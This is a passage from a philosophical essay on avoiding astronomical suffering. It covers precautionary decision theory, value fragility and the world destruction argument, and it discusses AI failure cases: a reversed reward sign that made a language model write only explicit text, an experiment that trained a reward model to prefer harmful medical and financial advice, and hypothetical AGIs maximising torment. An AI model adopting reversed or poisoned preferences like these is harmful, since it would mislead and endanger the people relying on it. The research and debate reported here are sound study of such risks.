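If Q is 0.5, going is better only when P is above 0.75. Tomasik suspects that 0.5 is too low for Q, given how often one dominant power has replaced another in Earth's past. If Q is 0.9, P would have to be above 0.95. We have seen no sign of aliens, and he finds it hard to be more than 75% confident that they would come, though he mentions an argument that the probability is quite high.

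He also considers a version in which the aliens are as likely as we are to lose control to an AI. If Q is 0.5 and a rogue AI causes R units of suffering, going is better when P is above (R + 0.5)/(R + 1). This threshold rises from 0.5 when a rogue AI causes no suffering to about 0.95 when it causes ten units, because most of the expected suffering then comes from rogue AIs, and human compassion makes little difference to that.

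The figure of 0.5 units for humane colonisation is the weakest part of the calculation. Tomasik points out that human colonists might cause more suffering than aliens, since they would be more likely to create minds like ours, whose pain we would recognise as suffering. If so, staying at home would be better whatever the value of P. The calculation also uses expected value and leaves out happiness.

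Applying maximin to the same figures, treated as fixed outcomes, shows how much the decision rule matters. If humane values are certain to stay in control, the worst outcome of going is 0.5 units and the worst outcome of staying is 1. Maximin then favours colonising space to keep the aliens out, even if the chance that they would come is one in a trillion. If there is any chance that humane values lose control, the two worst cases are equal and maximin can't choose between going and staying.

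The same calculation applies to nearer rivals. If a group's likely successors would cause twice as much suffering as the group would, excluding the group increases expected suffering whenever those successors have more than a 50% chance of getting the group's share.

### Can a milder precautionary rule be consistent?

Someone who abandons the veto might still want to prioritize avoiding catastrophe over ordinary benefits. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, argues that any reasonable rule of this kind conflicts with basic principles of rational choice. He bases this on a theorem he published in 2006, which shows that four conditions can't all hold.

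- *Precaution:* if two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, we should prefer the one less likely to do so, as long as neither chance is negligible and the difference is large enough.
- *Archimedes:* if an ordinary outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe makes up for it exactly.
- *Dominance:* if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, we shouldn't prefer the other.
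- *Total order:* we can rank any two options, and the rankings never run in a circle.

Peterson illustrates the Archimedes condition with a drug that becomes more likely to cause a fever instead of a headache. Some small reduction in its chance of killing the patient would make it exactly as attractive as before.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves a similar result from weaker assumptions. Better ordinary outcomes need only make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe, and needn't do so exactly. For example, suppose we treat differences in that chance below 1 in 1,000 as too small to matter, and compare eleven value systems. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Each of the others has a chance 1 in 2,000 higher than the one before, but its ordinary outcomes are better by enough to make it at least as good overall. The last should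 therefore be at least as good as the first. But the last has a 6 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, so Precaution ranks it below the first.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts Peterson's logic but not his assumptions. Applying Peterson's conditions means comparing possible outcomes, which requires knowing what they are. But supporters of precaution often worry about harms that nobody has thought of, as with the chemicals that turned out to damage the ozone layer. Unforeseen causes of astronomical suffering pose the same problem.

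Boyer-Kassem also objects that Precaution considers only the most likely catastrophe for each option. In his example, a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant can proceed in two ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first carries a 10% chance of a single fatal accident. The second could kill the team through any of five different accidents, each with a 4% chance, for a total of 20%. Precaution favours the second because 4% is less than 10%, although the second is twice as dangerous overall. In the same way, a value system with many unlikely routes to astronomical suffering could look safer than one with a single, more likely route. Stefánsson answers that we should treat accidents with the same result as one, and apply the condition only where there is clearly just one possible catastrophe. Any general precautionary principle should cover such simple cases, so a contradiction there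 is enough to be a problem.

The most important objection is to the Archimedes condition, which assumes that ordinary benefits can compensate for a catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem argues that people favour precaution because they think such benefits can't, so they have no reason to accept the condition. Peterson replied, and Boyer-Kassem stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

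Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, tries to avoid this dispute. He assumes only that at least one option in any list is acceptable, not that we can rank every pair of options or compare the likelihoods of all events.

Stewart's first theorem is about rules that treat all catastrophes alike. Suppose two value systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the first would usually cause a milder one than the second. If options with equal chances of catastrophe are equally acceptable, we may choose either. But if making a worse outcome less likely always improves an option, only the first is acceptable. Stewart concedes that supporters of precaution might not accept the assumption about equal chances.

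In his second theorem, an option is unacceptable if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause a catastrophe. This conflicts with the assumption that, for at least one pair of options, choosing the riskier one is acceptable.

| Result | Precautionary condition | Trade-off condition | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson's second theorem | Prefer the option sufficiently less likely to cause catastrophe | Some change in catastrophic risk compensates exactly | Total order, dominance |
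| Stefánsson's first theorem | Same as Peterson's | Better ordinary outcomes at least make up for some added risk | Transitivity, and catastrophe can become sufficiently more likely |
| Stewart's first theorem | Reject the option more likely to cause catastrophe; if equal, accept both | None | Making a worse outcome less likely improves an option |
| Stewart's second theorem | Reject the option sufficiently more likely to cause catastrophe | At least one substantially riskier option is acceptable | None beyond having an acceptable option |

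The second theorem is nearly true by definition, since a ban with no exceptions conflicts with any exception. It's still useful because it shows that supporters of precaution can't avoid the conflict just by saying that some values can't be compared. They have to refuse every substantial increase in catastrophic risk, whatever the benefit. Stefánsson finds a ban on all such trade-offs too implausible to deserve serious discussion, but people who accept a lexical threshold hold a very similar view. The theorems don't refute that view, but its supporters still have to answer Manson's objection.

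They also have to say where catastrophe begins. Stefánsson imagines a government that defines catastrophe as a certain number of patients in intensive care and must decide whether to lock down during a pandemic. Its experts expect at most one patient fewer than that number, so it decides to stay open for the sake of the economy. Then an unreliable expert predicts one more patient, which would reach the threshold, and no economic benefit could justify staying open. Similarly, if astronomical suffering began at exactly a trillion victims, a large enough benefit could justify risking one victim fewer than that, but nothing could justify risking the full trillion. Stefánsson argues that making the boundary vague leads either to preferences that run in a circle or to situations in which every option is forbidden.

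Stewart suggests weighing harms and benefits first and being cautious second. When we can't settle on one set of probabilities, we keep every option that has the highest expected value under at least one reasonable set. Among these, we choose the option whose lowest expected value across the reasonable sets is highest.

Suppose we have to choose between giving a region to value system F, giving it to G and excluding both. The estimates account for any wars that exclusion might cause and any successors that might take the region. On an optimistic estimate, F scores 10, G scores 6 and exclusion scores 0. On a pessimistic one, F scores −20, G scores 1 and exclusion scores 0. Exclusion isn't the best option on either estimate, so it drops out. G then beats F because its lowest score is 1 and F's is −20. But if G's pessimistic score were −1, exclusion would be the best option on that estimate.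 G would drop out instead, and exclusion would beat F. A change of two points in one estimate would therefore change the choice from G to exclusion.

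## Applying the test to one's own values

People who worry about astronomical suffering may be wrong to assume that they would pass a test for it. They don't want anyone punished forever, and they would check whether their robots could feel pain before building a trillion of them, but good intentions don't prevent every disaster. In the four-system example, the one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe from the decision-maker's own values was only an assumption. But even values directly opposed to suffering could create a real chance of catastrophe, because someone might make a small mistake in carrying them out, or an enemy might use them to decide what to threaten.

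### Two near misses

The small mistake could lead to a near miss, in which an attempt to realise good values almost succeeds but does great harm. Tomasik's essay on near misses, published on the website Reducing Suffering, is mainly about attempts to give human values to an artificial general intelligence (AGI).

In SignFlip, one of his two examples, an AGI contains a perfect representation of what humanity values, in the form of a function V that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. People tell the AGI to maximise V, but a cosmic ray strikes its memory and changes a plus to a minus. The AGI then maximises −V and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. The more precisely people have specified their values, the worse the result, because the AGI has a more exact description of what they would hate.

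Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, and independent teams could check for human mistakes, like the missing minus signs he remembers from college physics. But small errors sometimes reverse an instruction. In 2016 Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, received a fake Google security warning. A campaign aide meant to call it "illegitimate", and either that reply or gibberish would have kept hackers out of Podesta's account, but the aide typed "legitimate" and they got in.

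Something closer to SignFlip has happened to an AI system. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers trained a language model to continue pieces of text in ways that people would rate highly. A change to their code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model kept writing fluently. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

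In a more recent experiment, Puri and Prakash (2026, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*) deliberately reversed the preferences of a reward model, a system that scores answers so that other AI systems can learn from the scores. They trained it on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions, always marking the harmful answer as the better one. Before this training, the model preferred sound advice in all 799 test pairs. Afterwards, it preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of pairs from seven fields outside its training, but lost only about five points on a standard test of overall quality. A version trained to prefer politer medical answers still chose sound advice about 90% of the time. The reversal was far from complete on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On these, it preferred the harmful answer in only 17% of pairs after medical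 training and 37% after financial training.

Reversal is therefore hard to dismiss as pure fantasy, since a system can stay competent while its preferences reverse. Both cases are still far from SignFlip. The OpenAI model could do nothing worse than write offensive text, and Puri and Prakash had to use a thousand examples to teach the harmful preference.

Tomasik considers his other example, MisconfiguredMinds, slightly more realistic. People ask an AGI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The suffering would be much less concentrated than in SignFlip, because the AGI isn't trying to cause it, but it could still fill the cosmos.

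Near misses also happen without AI. Tomasik imagines an animal advocate, Anthony, who persuades Briana to care about animals because he wants her to protect them and their environment. Briana notices how much misery there is in the wild and campaigns to get rid of wilderness, so Anthony would have preferred her to take up stamp collecting instead. A real example is the Buddhist tradition of freeing doomed animals, which has become a business. Some organisations order birds in bulk to release them, and hunters wait nearby to catch them again. Tomasik presumes that concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes today, but thinks this may not hold in a future where much greater harm is possible.

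Whether suffering-focused values are safer than others depends on the mistake. A strong negative utilitarian would never ask for a universe full of happy minds, and so would avoid MisconfiguredMinds. That advantage disappears if the sign flips. Classical and negative utilitarians disagree about the best possible future but agree that the worst is one with as much suffering as possible, so reversing either view gives the same result. (A utilitarian who counted only happiness would escape this.)

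Unusually broad compassion can make both mistakes worse. Someone who persuades humanity to care about insects makes it more likely that a reversed future will contain vast numbers of tormented ants and cockroaches. In MisconfiguredMinds, the problem is that animal minds may take less computation to simulate than human ones. Tomasik's crude count gives a cow about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so simulating 28 cows might take as much computation as simulating one human. If a cow's suffering matters a tenth as much as a human's, a cosmos of disturbed cows would be almost three times as bad as a cosmos of disturbed humans.

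### The one-in-a-million calculation

People who want more of something rare lose little if their goal is reversed. Most futures contain very few paperclips compared with the number they could contain, so a paperclip maximiser that became a minimiser could remove only those few. People who want less of something rare have much more to lose. If the universe contains only a tiny fraction of the suffering it could hold, removing that suffering would make things slightly better, but reversing the goal could make them enormously worse.

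Tomasik puts rough numbers on this. Let 1 be the greatest amount of suffering that the reachable universe could contain, and suppose that the default future contains a millionth of it. Values that oppose suffering can at best remove that millionth. A reversed sign would raise the total from a millionth to 1. If q is the probability of reversal, the expected change in suffering is

q × (1 − 10^-6) − (1 − q) × 10^-6 = q − 10^-6

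So if q is above one in a million, the existence of values that oppose suffering increases expected suffering.

Tomasik chose the millionth only as an illustration, and the threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Values do harm when the chance of reversal exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million |
| Without a reversal, the values remove only a tenth of the default suffering | about 1 in 10 million |
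| A reversal causes only a thousandth of the greatest possible suffering | 1 in 1,000 |
| The default future contains a hundredth of the greatest possible suffering | 1 in 100 |

The calculation also leaves out happiness. Suppose a classical utilitarian regards the best possible future as being as good as the worst is bad, and the default future as close to neutral. If the only possible results are complete success and complete reversal, trying to realise those values is worthwhile in expectation as long as the chance of reversal is below one half. A strong negative utilitarian should worry about the same reversal even at odds of one in a million.

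Tomasik compares a world in which some values oppose suffering with a world in which none do, but nearly everyone already dislikes suffering. A reversed version of ordinary human values would therefore be horrifying with or without one more negative utilitarian. For a particular person, the test depends on how much their influence adds to the chance or severity of a reversal, compared with how much suffering it would otherwise prevent. Both amounts could be tiny, and the calculation doesn't determine which is larger.

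Nobody can say with confidence whether q is above one in a million. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion prompted by the OpenAI bug, one participant considered an AI trained from scratch on the reverse of its intended objective. They put the chance that it would kill everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million, since it would in all likelihood fail to learn. Another participant first put the chance of a catastrophe at roughly one in 3,000, then lowered it to about one in 30,000 after hearing an argument that people would switch off a system that went wrong in this way. They still took the risk seriously, partly because such a bug had already occurred at a major company. Their lower figure is more than thirty times Tomasik's threshold. The estimate of under one in a million is little help in deciding whether q is below the threshold, because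 the person who gave it was estimating the chance of extinction, not of maximal suffering, and stopped at a million only out of a general wariness of very small probabilities.

Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no overall view on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. He suspects it does a lot of good among people who can research these puzzles, and thinks wider concern helps produce such people. He is less sure about trying to write concern for suffering into an AGI. The risk of a near miss is almost zero if nobody tries to give an AGI human values, and zero if the attempt succeeds perfectly, so it must peak somewhere in between. Better work on the problem could therefore raise the risk for a while before lowering it.

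He also doubts that near misses are clearly worse than complete misses. The AGI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid creating minds in the worst kinds of agony, while a paperclip maximiser would have no objection to torture that served its purposes. It seems right for someone who uses expected value to leave the matter open. Someone who uses the veto doesn't need to estimate q and would have to exclude even their own values.

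### Keeping away from outcomes worse than death

SignFlip is so terrible because the AGI contains a detailed account of what people value, which is also an account of what they dread. One response is to leave that account out. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, recommends keeping the design of an AGI far away from any design that could produce a fate worse than death, meaning an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AGI that maximises V is very close to such a design, since changing one sign would make it maximise −V.

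He is also concerned about threats. If an AGI gives in to them, its enemies can threaten to bring about whatever V ranks last, which makes that outcome more likely. People with strong views about suffering have a similar weakness. For example, an extortionist could demand that someone with a strict lexical threshold give up a galaxy of happy people to spare a single victim. A reputation for never giving in would remove the reason to make such threats, but a person who believes that nothing matters more than the victim will find it hard to earn one.

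Yudkowsky first considers adding a decoy to the AGI's goals. The AGI would maximise V + W, where the worst thing that could exist according to W is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. If the sign flipped, the AGI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips, and an extortionist would threaten to print them. The decoy fails because an intelligent AGI would realise that the papers are a danger only because W is one of its goals. The easiest way to prevent them would be to leave W out when designing its successor, which would then have no decoy.

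A better decoy might be some harmless event that would happen at least once anyway, so that the AGI had a reason to keep opposing it. The designers would have to choose its weight carefully, so that the AGI made a small effort to prevent the event without neglecting everything else. Even then, the decoy wouldn't help if an error reversed V and left W unchanged.

Yudkowsky would prefer that an early AGI never represent complete human values. It would carry out limited tasks and avoid affecting the world except in ways its operators had approved. If people trained it by labelling examples, they could give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad". If a sign error reversed its goals, the AGI might still kill everyone, but it wouldn't have the information to work out which outcomes people fear more than death.

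He doesn't think designers can avoid ordinary catastrophes this way, because anything powerful enough to save the world is a small change away from something that would destroy it. They can only try to prevent the errors, just as we accept that a calculator that answers 34 is very similar to one that answers −34. Fates worse than death are a much smaller target than extinction, so designers have more room to avoid them.

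Two commenters on Arbital, a website that hosts the principle, saw problems with it. One pointed out that an AGI that can't distinguish death from something worse wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die. It would also be indifferent between human extinction and endless torment. The other couldn't see how a machine could learn what people value without learning just as much about what they don't. To learn that people value being free of pain, it has to compare that state with being in pain.

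Using a single label for everything bad partly answers the second reader, but it makes the first reader's problem unavoidable. This is especially awkward for suffering-focused people, because the difference between death and something worse is central to their view. They might accept losing that distinction for the sake of safety, but their machine would then give preventing torture no more priority than preventing a painless death, so it would be badly suited to the task that mattered most to them.

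### Trusting only one's present self

Yudkowsky's principle is meant to protect people from a machine that gets their values wrong. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) applies a common argument about AI to other people, considering whether people should be just as afraid of each other, since their values differ too. It then applies the same argument to oneself.

The argument starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. A future with everything people care about except their dislike of boredom, for example, might consist of one perfect experience repeated forever. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary choices but disagree completely about which of all possible arrangements of the universe is best. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that giving to charity is good under nearly all moral theories. Taken to extremes, however, utilitarianism would require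 covering the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would require spending all our time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

If this argument is a reason to fear an AI with slightly wrong values, it seems to be a reason to fear human beings too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky thinks would have lost nearly all its value. Classical and negative utilitarians often think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities, but with unlimited power the first group would create bliss and the second nothingness. Even classical utilitarians might split over the exact definition of perfect pleasure, and each faction would then see the others as paperclip maximisers wasting their galaxies.

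The argument would also exclude a person's own future self. Values can shift slightly after a book, a love affair or a minor illness, so if slight differences in values are enough to ruin the future, a person could accept only their present self as ruler of the universe.

Carlsmith explores this line of thought without endorsing it, and says it isn't Yudkowsky's view either. He thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would. In his view, much of the problem comes from imagining that one agent becomes dictator of everything and optimises without restraint. People have always had different aims, and checks and balances have largely kept any one of them from gaining absolute power. He adds that a balance of power isn't enough by itself, because a universe divided between agents that want staples and agents that want thumbtacks might not contain much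 of value.

Carlsmith's argument is about lost value, not suffering. A galaxy devoted to a mistaken definition of perfect pleasure might be a terrible waste, but nobody in it would be in pain, so it would pass a test for astronomical suffering. Most small differences in values probably cause this kind of waste. It is therefore harder to show that a stranger's values could cause astronomical suffering than that they could waste a galaxy.

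As in Carlsmith's version, a strict enough worst-case test for suffering rules out more and more people, including some who are very like oneself. Carlsmith's version still leaves one person, because a person's present values always match themselves. The suffering test may leave no one, since even a dictator whose values never changed could make a sign error or give in to an extortionist.

### Convergence, overlap and population growth

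One hopeful reply to Carlsmith's argument is that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith considers this a strong and convenient hypothesis that still needs defending. In *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, Stafiniak and Claude, an AI model, (2026) argue that the claim that value is fragile fails whether or not values converge. If values do converge, they must do so from starting points as distant as Aztec child sacrifice and Scandinavian social democracy, so small differences can't be fatal. If they don't, there is no single set of human values for an AI to miss. That leaves the political problem of people wanting different things, which humanity has dealt with for thousands of years.

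The second half of this argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because a person who loses the future to a rival has still lost it, even if we call the problem political. The first half is reassuring only if people reflect before they use their power. Stafiniak and Claude themselves think the real danger is that a powerful system will permanently lock in values that are stable, coherent and monstrous.

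Forethought considers a more modest possibility, in which people converge only partly and reach a very good future through trade. It thinks this is likelier than widespread agreement, although threats could cancel or even reverse the gains from trade. Even full convergence would solve only part of the problem of suffering. If everyone shared the same values, no rival groups would be left to fight over them, but reversing the sign of those values would do just as much damage.

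People may not need to converge much, because their concerns already overlap. Almost everyone wants food, safety and air to breathe, and most people care at least a little about whether others get what they want. So people with completely different ideas of the perfect galaxy might be content with a future that gave some weight to all of their wishes.

They probably agree most about the worst outcomes. Tomasik finds it hard to imagine that most humans will soon want to create as much suffering as possible. He thinks human brains are similar enough, and basic instincts strong enough, to prevent the very worst changes in values, whereas an AGI might have no such protection. He still worries about milder changes, such as the world's elites reviving religions that approve of eternal torment.

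How much fragility matters also depends on which mistakes are likely. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Katja Grace's comparison to human faces. Faces could be called fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but AI systems that generate pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose. Similarly, a reversed sign could be catastrophic but also a mistake that competent designers almost never make. That is a good reason to think q is small, though it can't show that q is below one in a million.

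A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay argues that if it is bad for someone whenever people with different values gain power, then ordinary population growth is bad for them too, because it reduces their relative power. Someone in a world of 8 billion people has, on average, a tenth of the relative power they would have in a world of 800 million. The reader doubts that this makes the larger world worse for them, and concludes that if the argument against AI applies equally to population growth, there is something wrong with the argument.

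This is a strong objection to the idea that adding people with different values always makes things worse, because people with different aims can still benefit from each other through trade and shared inventions. It is a weaker objection to the fear of a dictator, since a larger population doesn't obviously make it easier for one person to seize the universe. It is also a problem for the veto. Each birth slightly raises the chance that somebody will one day cause astronomical suffering, so the veto would have to apply to ordinary families as well as to people who want to rule galaxies.

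### Being wrong about what suffers

A person can have excellent values, act on them perfectly and still be mistaken about which things can suffer. A group that cares only about preventing suffering, but believes that only biological brains can feel, might replace livestock and people in dangerous jobs with machines run by software. If the software can suffer, the group has created what it most wanted to prevent, and nothing in its values would lead it to stop. Conversely, a group that wrongly believed some simple physical process was agonising might use the resources of whole galaxies to suppress it and leave real victims without help.

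*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns that powerful AI could lock in society's current blind spots of this kind. Suffering-focused people may have fewer blind spots than most, because they spend more time looking for victims that others overlook. But they rely on the same limited science of consciousness as everyone else, and if they acted on it across a large share of the future, one mistake could affect an enormous number of minds.

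Suppose the group runs 10^30 copies of a program and is 99.9% sure that the program isn't in pain. Because the copies are identical, either all of them are in pain or none are, so the chance of astronomical suffering is one in a thousand. To reduce that chance to one in a million, the group would have to be 99.9999% sure. Examining its own motives wouldn't help, because its doubt is about the program. It is hard to see what could justify that much confidence when so little is known about which computations can suffer.

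## Which value systems pass, and under what limits

If people devoted to preventing suffering can still cause it by accident, a value system with fewer needs might cause less. The table lists five candidates.

| Value system | What it avoids | How it could still lead to astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|
| An empty future | Having any inhabitants who could suffer | Newcomers take the region, or life evolves there |
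| Aims that need no minds | Cruelty and punishment as goals | Its workers, experiments or simulations may feel pain |
| Happiness-only utilitarianism | Turning into a quest for suffering if its sign flips | It accepts any amount of suffering that adds happiness |
| Modest aims | Any need for a large share | One star can hold astronomical suffering, and others take the rest |
| An absolute ban on inflicting severe suffering | Torture, cruel experiments and cruel threats | Its followers misjudge what suffers, or don't stop others |

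### Four candidates that keep a share

A paperclip maximiser doesn't want minds for their own sake, but it might build sentient workers to run its mines. Tomasik suggests that an agent that minimises something, such as cancer or death, might cause less suffering. A cancer minimiser would have little to do once no living tissue was left, though it might search the galaxy for places where cancer could evolve. A death minimiser seems more dangerous, because it could keep tormented beings alive forever. As a more human example, Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) mentions people who might want as much of space as possible to stay untouched. They would need guards but hardly any workers.

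Happiness-only utilitarians want to maximize total happiness and give suffering no weight. If an error reversed their aim, they would try to get rid of happiness, which doesn't require hurting anyone. Threats to create suffering wouldn't influence them either. But their indifference to suffering makes them dangerous even when nothing has gone wrong. Ajantaival (2022), in an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, describes a vast population that is close to the greatest possible bliss and would reach it if someone created a smaller population in hell. Suppose this would raise a trillion people from 99% of the greatest possible bliss to 100%. A happiness-only utilitarian would accept any number of hellish lives in exchange, while a classical utilitarian who considers one hellish life as bad as one perfectly blissful life is good would accept almost ten billion.

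Modest aims are ones that a small amount of resources can satisfy. In Forethought's model of an auction of space, most people are "easygoers", who would be content with a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way. They bid up prices nearby and leave the distant galaxies to two rarer groups. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds, and "rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. The easygoers end up with about one in a hundred billion of the reachable star systems, so if every group had the same rate of disaster per star, the easygoers would cause only a tiny part of the expected suffering. But a single star might support 10^25 minds, so even their share is large enough for an s-risk. Their modesty also doesn't ensure that the bodhisattvas, rather than the rivals, get the rest.

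People who want little now may later want much more. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that enormous wealth can shift people's attention to whichever of their wishes are hardest to satisfy. Someone who already has a perfect home and all the friends they could want might start using galaxies to make copies of themselves. Forethought still recommends giving easily satisfied views a small share of resources, because this would take so little from everyone else.

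Of the four, I would expect an absolute ban on inflicting severe suffering to be the safest.

Ajantaival discusses *ahimsa*, the best-known rule of this kind, which many Jains and Buddhists try to follow by never hurting a sentient being in word or deed. A society that kept this rule would never torture, run cruel experiments, or create suffering minds to extort concessions. But people who only avoid causing harm themselves may leave wild animals to starve, or refuse to use force against a cruel neighbour. They may also lose their region to extortion. Forethought notes that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and that others could extort most of their resources without carrying out a threat.

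The ban also needs a rule about risk. A ban that covers only suffering people inflict knowingly would allow accidental suffering, while one that covers any action with some chance of causing severe suffering would exclude nearly every value system, just as a veto would.

### Why losing control matters so much

A strict veto would exclude all these value systems, because their holders could make a mistake or lose control of their region. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose any group has a 1 in 10 chance of losing control, and whoever takes over has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. Even a group with harmless aims then has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe.

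A group's aims still matter a great deal when they are dangerous. A movement for endless punishment that had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe while in control would have a total risk of about 45%. A group whose aims carried a 1 in 10,000 risk would have a total risk of about 1 in 900. But making those aims a hundred times safer would reduce the second group's total risk by only about 8%, because nearly all of it comes from losing control. So once a value system is reasonably humane, its holders would probably do more good by securing their institutions than by perfecting their ethics.

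### The world destruction argument

An empty future seems to avoid the risk of worst-case suffering because it would have no people who could make mistakes. The usual objection is that wanting such a future would justify killing everyone.

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that we aim for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is certain to reduce suffering. Negative utilitarianism therefore requires the ruler to use it, and Smart assumed we would call this wicked.

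Popper also held two principles that the "benevolent world-exploder" might violate, one against tyranny and one in favour of tolerating the tolerant. Smart answered that tyranny is bad largely because it leads to misery in the long run, and nobody would be alive to suffer that misery after the weapon went off. If the principles did conflict with negative utilitarianism, anyone who took negative utilitarianism seriously would have to give it priority.

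This objection is also a problem for people who accept a lexical threshold. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it in 1955 against his own view, which included such a threshold.

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that traditional (classical) utilitarianism has a very similar problem. Suppose someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines, whose total wellbeing would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if the victims live in a paradise without any suffering. Dale Jamieson described such a replacement argument in 1984, but philosophers have barely mentioned it since, while continuing to cite the corresponding argument against negative utilitarianism.

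Replacement can also increase suffering. If a population with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering is killed and replaced by one with 1,000 of happiness and 500 of suffering, the net total rises from 90 to 500. A traditional utilitarian would therefore approve of the killing, but a negative utilitarian would not.

### Are the two cases really alike?

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1989 that a classical utilitarian could be a benevolent world-exploder only if they were as pessimistic as Schopenhauer and thought that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy. Knutsson replies that no such pessimism is needed, because even if everyone alive now were happy, killing them would still be right for a classical utilitarian if their replacements would be happier.

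One could also object that traditional utilitarianism recommends killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson finds this objection too unclear to assess, because nobody has explained how to count possible situations, and in some of them only the traditional utilitarian would kill everyone.

Knutsson even thinks the traditional utilitarian's killings are worse. We often accept killing to prevent harm, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, but killing people to make room for happier ones seems much harder to justify. That is true, but the ruler's victims are not attackers, and most don't want to die. Killing contented people to spare them a few toothaches is very different from putting down an animal in agony.

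Knutsson's more radical defence is that the victims have no positive wellbeing to lose. On this view, what we call pleasure is only the relative absence of discomfort. Knutsson reports never having noticed an experience that was better than neutral, though most people would say they have had many. Knutsson accepts that the disagreement may rest on basic judgements that neither side can prove.

Classical and negative utilitarianism seem about equally bad in the simplest cases, since each would destroy a paradise for a trivial gain. They differ more in how much room they leave for compromise. If there are 10^22 reachable star systems, a classical utilitarian could promise to leave ours alone and still get almost everything they wanted. A negative utilitarian who had kept the rest of space empty would see Earth as the only problem left. A strict follower of either theory would still kill everyone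 if doing so were certain to produce the better total, so anyone who finds this intolerable has a reason to reject both. They could still give priority to suffering within a view that includes rights.

The world destruction argument has much less force when the region is already uninhabited.

### Why minimalists advise against seeking an empty world

Ajantaival defends minimalist views, which include strong negative utilitarianism. On these views, the best world is the one with the fewest problems, such as suffering or unmet needs. An empty world is perfect by this standard, but so is a world full of people whose lives have no problems. By the same standard, an empty world is better than a near-perfect paradise in which one person has a trivial pain.

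To make this easier to accept, Ajantaival asks us to imagine creating the imperfect world from nothing instead of destroying it. If we would hesitate to create a world that contained torture, perhaps we object to ending one only because we are biased towards leaving things as they are. The argument works well for an empty region, where the choice is whether to create anyone, but is less convincing for Earth, whose inhabitants already have plans and attachments. Ajantaival can treat the two choices alike only by assuming that nothing matters except what people experience.

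Ajantaival argues that, in practice, minimalists shouldn't try to bring about an empty world. One reason is that nearly everyone else would hate it, while nearly everyone would help to prevent the worst futures. Minimalists also see much less difference between no future and a decent one than between a decent future and a terrible one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a decent future contains 1 unit of suffering, a terrible one contains 1,000, and the chance of the terrible one is 10%. Expected suffering is then about 101 units. A campaign with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing any future at all would reduce this by about 0.1 units. If the resulting hostility raised the chance of the terrible future from 10% to 10.1%, it would add about 1 unit, ten times that reduction. Working with others to cut that chance from 10% to 9% would reduce expected suffering by about 10 units.

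Minimalists also don't know what would follow human extinction. Wild animals would have more room, and nobody would be left to help them. Another species capable of settling space might evolve, or aliens might arrive. Knutsson also lists considerations on the other side: extinction would stop humans from spreading suffering beyond Earth, and Earth might become uninhabitable before a successor evolved. Ajantaival adds that a civilisation able and willing to end all suffering on Earth would probably do more good by surviving to prevent suffering elsewhere.

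The available methods also don't resemble Smart's painless weapon. War and engineered diseases would probably leave survivors. Knutsson thinks artificial general intelligence is more likely to kill everyone, but it might then spread through space and create far more sentient beings than it killed.

These are good reasons for actual minimalists not to destroy the world, and Ajantaival recommends that they treat non-violence as absolute in practice. Smart's ruler, however, has a perfect weapon and no uncertainty. Knutsson concedes that teaching people never to kill doesn't remove the problem, because a utilitarian theory still counts killing everyone as right if that would have the best results. It might even be best for a president or dictator to be prepared to kill everyone.

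### What a limit on use has to do

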